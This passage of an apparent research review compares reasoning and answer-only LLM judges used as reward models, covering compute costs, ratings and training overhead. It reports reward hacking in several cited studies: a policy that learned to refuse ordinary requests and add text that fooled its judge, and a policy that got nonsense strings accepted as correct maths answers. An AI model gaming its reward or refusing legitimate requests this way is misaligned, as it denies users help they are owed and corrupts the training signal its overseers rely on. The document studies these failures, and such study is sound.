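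The table above compares judges of the same size, so the reasoning judge always uses more compute. A comparison at equal compute needs a larger answer-only judge. If a prompt, two stories and the instructions come to 3,000 tokens, a 14B answer-only judge uses 84 trillion FLOPs to read them. An 8B reasoning judge uses 48 trillion to read the same text and reaches 84 trillion after writing 2,250 tokens. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the compute for both judges, so they still match when the reasoning judge writes 2,250 tokens per judgment.

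| Judge | FLOPs per judgment (trillions) | Top-five rating of its 4B policy |
|---|---|---|
| 4B answer-only | 24 | 1467 |
| 8B answer-only | 48 | 1513 |
| 8B reasoning | 48, plus 16 per 1,000 tokens written | 1488 |
| 14B answer-only | 84 | 1630 |
| 14B reasoning | 84, plus 28 per 1,000 tokens written | 1437 |

At equal compute, the 14B answer-only judge's policy therefore leads by 142 points, equivalent to winning about 69% of comparisons. But Raychev and colleagues don't report how much their reasoning judges wrote, and 2,250 tokens may be too high. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 43, 200 and 982 tokens for 8B Qwen3 judges trained to reason at low, medium and high effort. Those judges scored one response at a time, so comparing two stories might take more tokens. At 982 tokens, the 14B answer-only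 judge would use about 1.3 times as much compute as the 8B reasoning judge.

Comparing the smaller answer-only judges with the 8B reasoning judge requires no assumption about length. The 8B answer-only judge led the reasoning judge by 25 points, a statistically unclear difference, and used less compute. The 4B one came within 21 points of the reasoning judge with at most half the compute.

The policy's own compute matters too. By the earlier rules for generating and training, plus 2N per token for the frozen reference model, a 4B policy uses about 120 trillion FLOPs on a 3,000-token pair. Judging in both orders with the 14B answer-only judge adds 168 trillion, making 288 trillion in total. An 8B policy with a 4B answer-only judge also uses 288 trillion, and its rating is 1645, close to the 4B policy's 1630. The larger judge therefore improved the rating about as much as the larger policy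 did, and the 4B policy takes half as much compute to run after training.

### How much depends on the reference evaluator

All these ratings come from one evaluator, which closely resembles the answer-only judges. It is a Qwen3 model that answers without reasoning and, like them, was trained by supervised fine-tuning. A policy that scores well with an answer-only judge might therefore score well with the reference evaluator even if its stories are no better. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it.

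Raychev and colleagues had a second judge, the 235B Qwen3 model, compare stories from the highest-rated stage of four runs. It preferred the policy trained with the answer-only judge in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, interval 41.7% to 63.1%), with 17 of 40 for the 4B judges and 25 of 40 for the 14B judges. They call this inconclusive. Their ratings imply a much stronger preference. The peak gaps of 135 and 269 points would predict about 60 wins in 80, and even the low ends of the intervals for those gaps would predict about 50. The second judge is also an answer-only Qwen3 model, so people or a judge from another model family might disagree with the ratings even more.

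The two formats also had different training, so the results compare two training recipes and cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. Each setting has only one training run, and the intervals cover the sampling of comparisons, not variation between training runs. A high rating also doesn't guarantee varied writing. With a 4B policy and a 4B answer-only judge, 94% of the stories at the peak rating had the same opening line.

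Liu, Yu and colleagues found the opposite using a reasoning model as the reference, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained answer-only judges of up to 14B parameters on its scores. They trained 4B and 8B reasoning judges to imitate its written reasoning, then trained them further with GRPO. The policies trained with answer-only judges all ended in severe reward hacking, although larger judges delayed it. The policies trained with reasoning judges kept earning higher scores from the reference model.

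The 4B reasoning judge did this with slightly lower agreement with the reference on the fixed test, 85.9 compared with 87.8 for the 14B answer-only judge. It probably also used less compute. On a 1,000-token input, it could write 2,500 tokens before using as much compute as the 14B judge, and the 8B version was measured at 982 tokens.

A Llama 3.1 8B policy trained by the 4B reasoning judge learned to get high scores by refusing ordinary requests and adding text that led the judge to rate the refusals as correct. The team found this strategy in all 100 outputs they inspected. GPT-4.1 also rated these outputs highly on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, where the policy scored 89.6% in creative writing. The reference's ratings therefore clearly favor the small reasoning judge, even though the policy it trained would have refused users' requests.

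In both studies, the winning judges had learned to answer in the same way as the reference evaluator, and this similarity may explain much of both results. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by GRPO alone, as Raychev and colleagues did, the policies trained with those judges also ended up reward hacking. Only judges that had copied the reference evaluator's reasoning trained policies that the evaluator rated highly.

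### Other training experiments

Some experiments favour reasoning over a scalar model. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* used each of three reward models to train a Qwen3-4B policy for 100 steps: a 4B scalar model, a 4B judge and LatentRM, a hybrid that scores responses with the help of generated reasoning. LatentRM's policy won 51.5% of comparisons against the judge's policy, 58.5% against the scalar model's and 56.9% against the untrained model, so the scalar model may have made its policy slightly worse. A separate model, Qwen3.7-plus, compared the responses, and the win rates were corrected for length, but each reward model had only one training run. LatentRM and the scalar model were built on the same 4B base, so the test doesn't show whether a larger scalar model would have closed the gap.

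*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32B writing model with a pairwise reasoning judge of the same size. The writing model improved steadily, while a version trained with a scalar reward model began reward hacking. In creative writing, models that reward-hack often add long explanations of how well they have met the request. The two versions also used different training algorithms, which may explain part of the difference.

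The evidence from maths points the other way. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used small verifiers to check whether a policy's final answers matched the known ones. Fine-tuning a 1.5B reasoning verifier raised its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73, but the policy averaged 57.3 on six maths tests with the original verifier and 55.6 with the fine-tuned one. After about 450 training iterations, the policy was getting single brackets and strings of nonsense accepted as correct answers.

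A 3B verifier that answers without reasoning was much more robust. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of those based on GPT-4o's checks throughout training. In a separate test that placed misleading text before wrong answers, it accepted 0.2% of the wrong answers, while the fine-tuned reasoning verifier accepted 35%. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives misleading text more ways to influence the verifier. But the 3B verifier was also twice the size and trained differently, so the lack of reasoning may not be the only cause.

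A larger reward model can train a better policy even when it scores about the same as a smaller one on preference tests. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports this for a 1.8B and a 7B reward model, with the 7B one training much better policies. Llama 3.1 8B also scored 6.7% higher on average when trained with the 7B model than with another team's 72B reward model, so how a reward model is trained can matter more than its size. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tested reward models from 7B to 72B and found that the largest trained the best policy, while the smaller ones gave noisier rewards that hurt maths and coding.

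### What a slow judge adds to a training run

Jiao and colleagues' argument that grading can run in the background holds only if the judge grades responses as fast as the policy generates them. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025), each training step produces 512 responses, and a judge checks each against an average of 11.5 criteria, for a total of 5,888 calls. Generation takes 40 seconds, the update 15 and grading 60, so grading more than doubles the length of the step. Using the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge cut grading to 18 seconds and lowered the policy's final score only slightly. If grading ran entirely alongside generation, a step would take about 75 seconds with the slower judge and 55 with the faster one, which is the length of a step without grading.

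Real systems don't overlap the work perfectly. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that steps with background grading still took 43.5% longer than steps with simple rule-based rewards, or 7.7% longer with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge. Calling the judge less often also helps. Huang and colleagues used their model only on answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, and it added 25.7% to training time.

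Step times don't count the extra hardware needed to run the judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues used 32 A100 chips to train the policy and another 32 to run the reasoning judge for about 120 hours, so the judge accounted for half of roughly 7,700 chip-hours. Some of the capacity reserved for a judge can also go unused. *RollPacker* (2025) describes systems that reserve a quarter of their chips for a judge, and reports that a 7B judge used only 22.6% of its chip's capacity. At those rates, about 19% of the whole system's capacity would go unused. RollPacker avoids this by running the judge and the policy on the same chips.

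Slow judges also limit experiments. Wang, Zeng and colleagues found reasoning judges about a hundred times slower than scalar models, so they tested different versions of the training data on scalar models and trained a reasoning judge only on the best one.

Pairwise judging raises the compute further. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with a judge that scored each response separately. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, Guo and colleagues trained a 7B policy with RRM-32B, which compared each of eight responses with four others. The policy improved steadily on science and general knowledge questions, but they did not test a scalar model for comparison.

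That design takes 32 comparisons per prompt. With a 200-token prompt and 1,000-token responses, RRM-32B would use 3.4 times as much compute just to read its inputs as a 70B scalar model would need to score all eight responses. An 8B judge could write about 425 tokens per comparison before exceeding the 70B model's compute. If both models judged only one pair of these responses, the 8B judge could write about 18,800 tokens.
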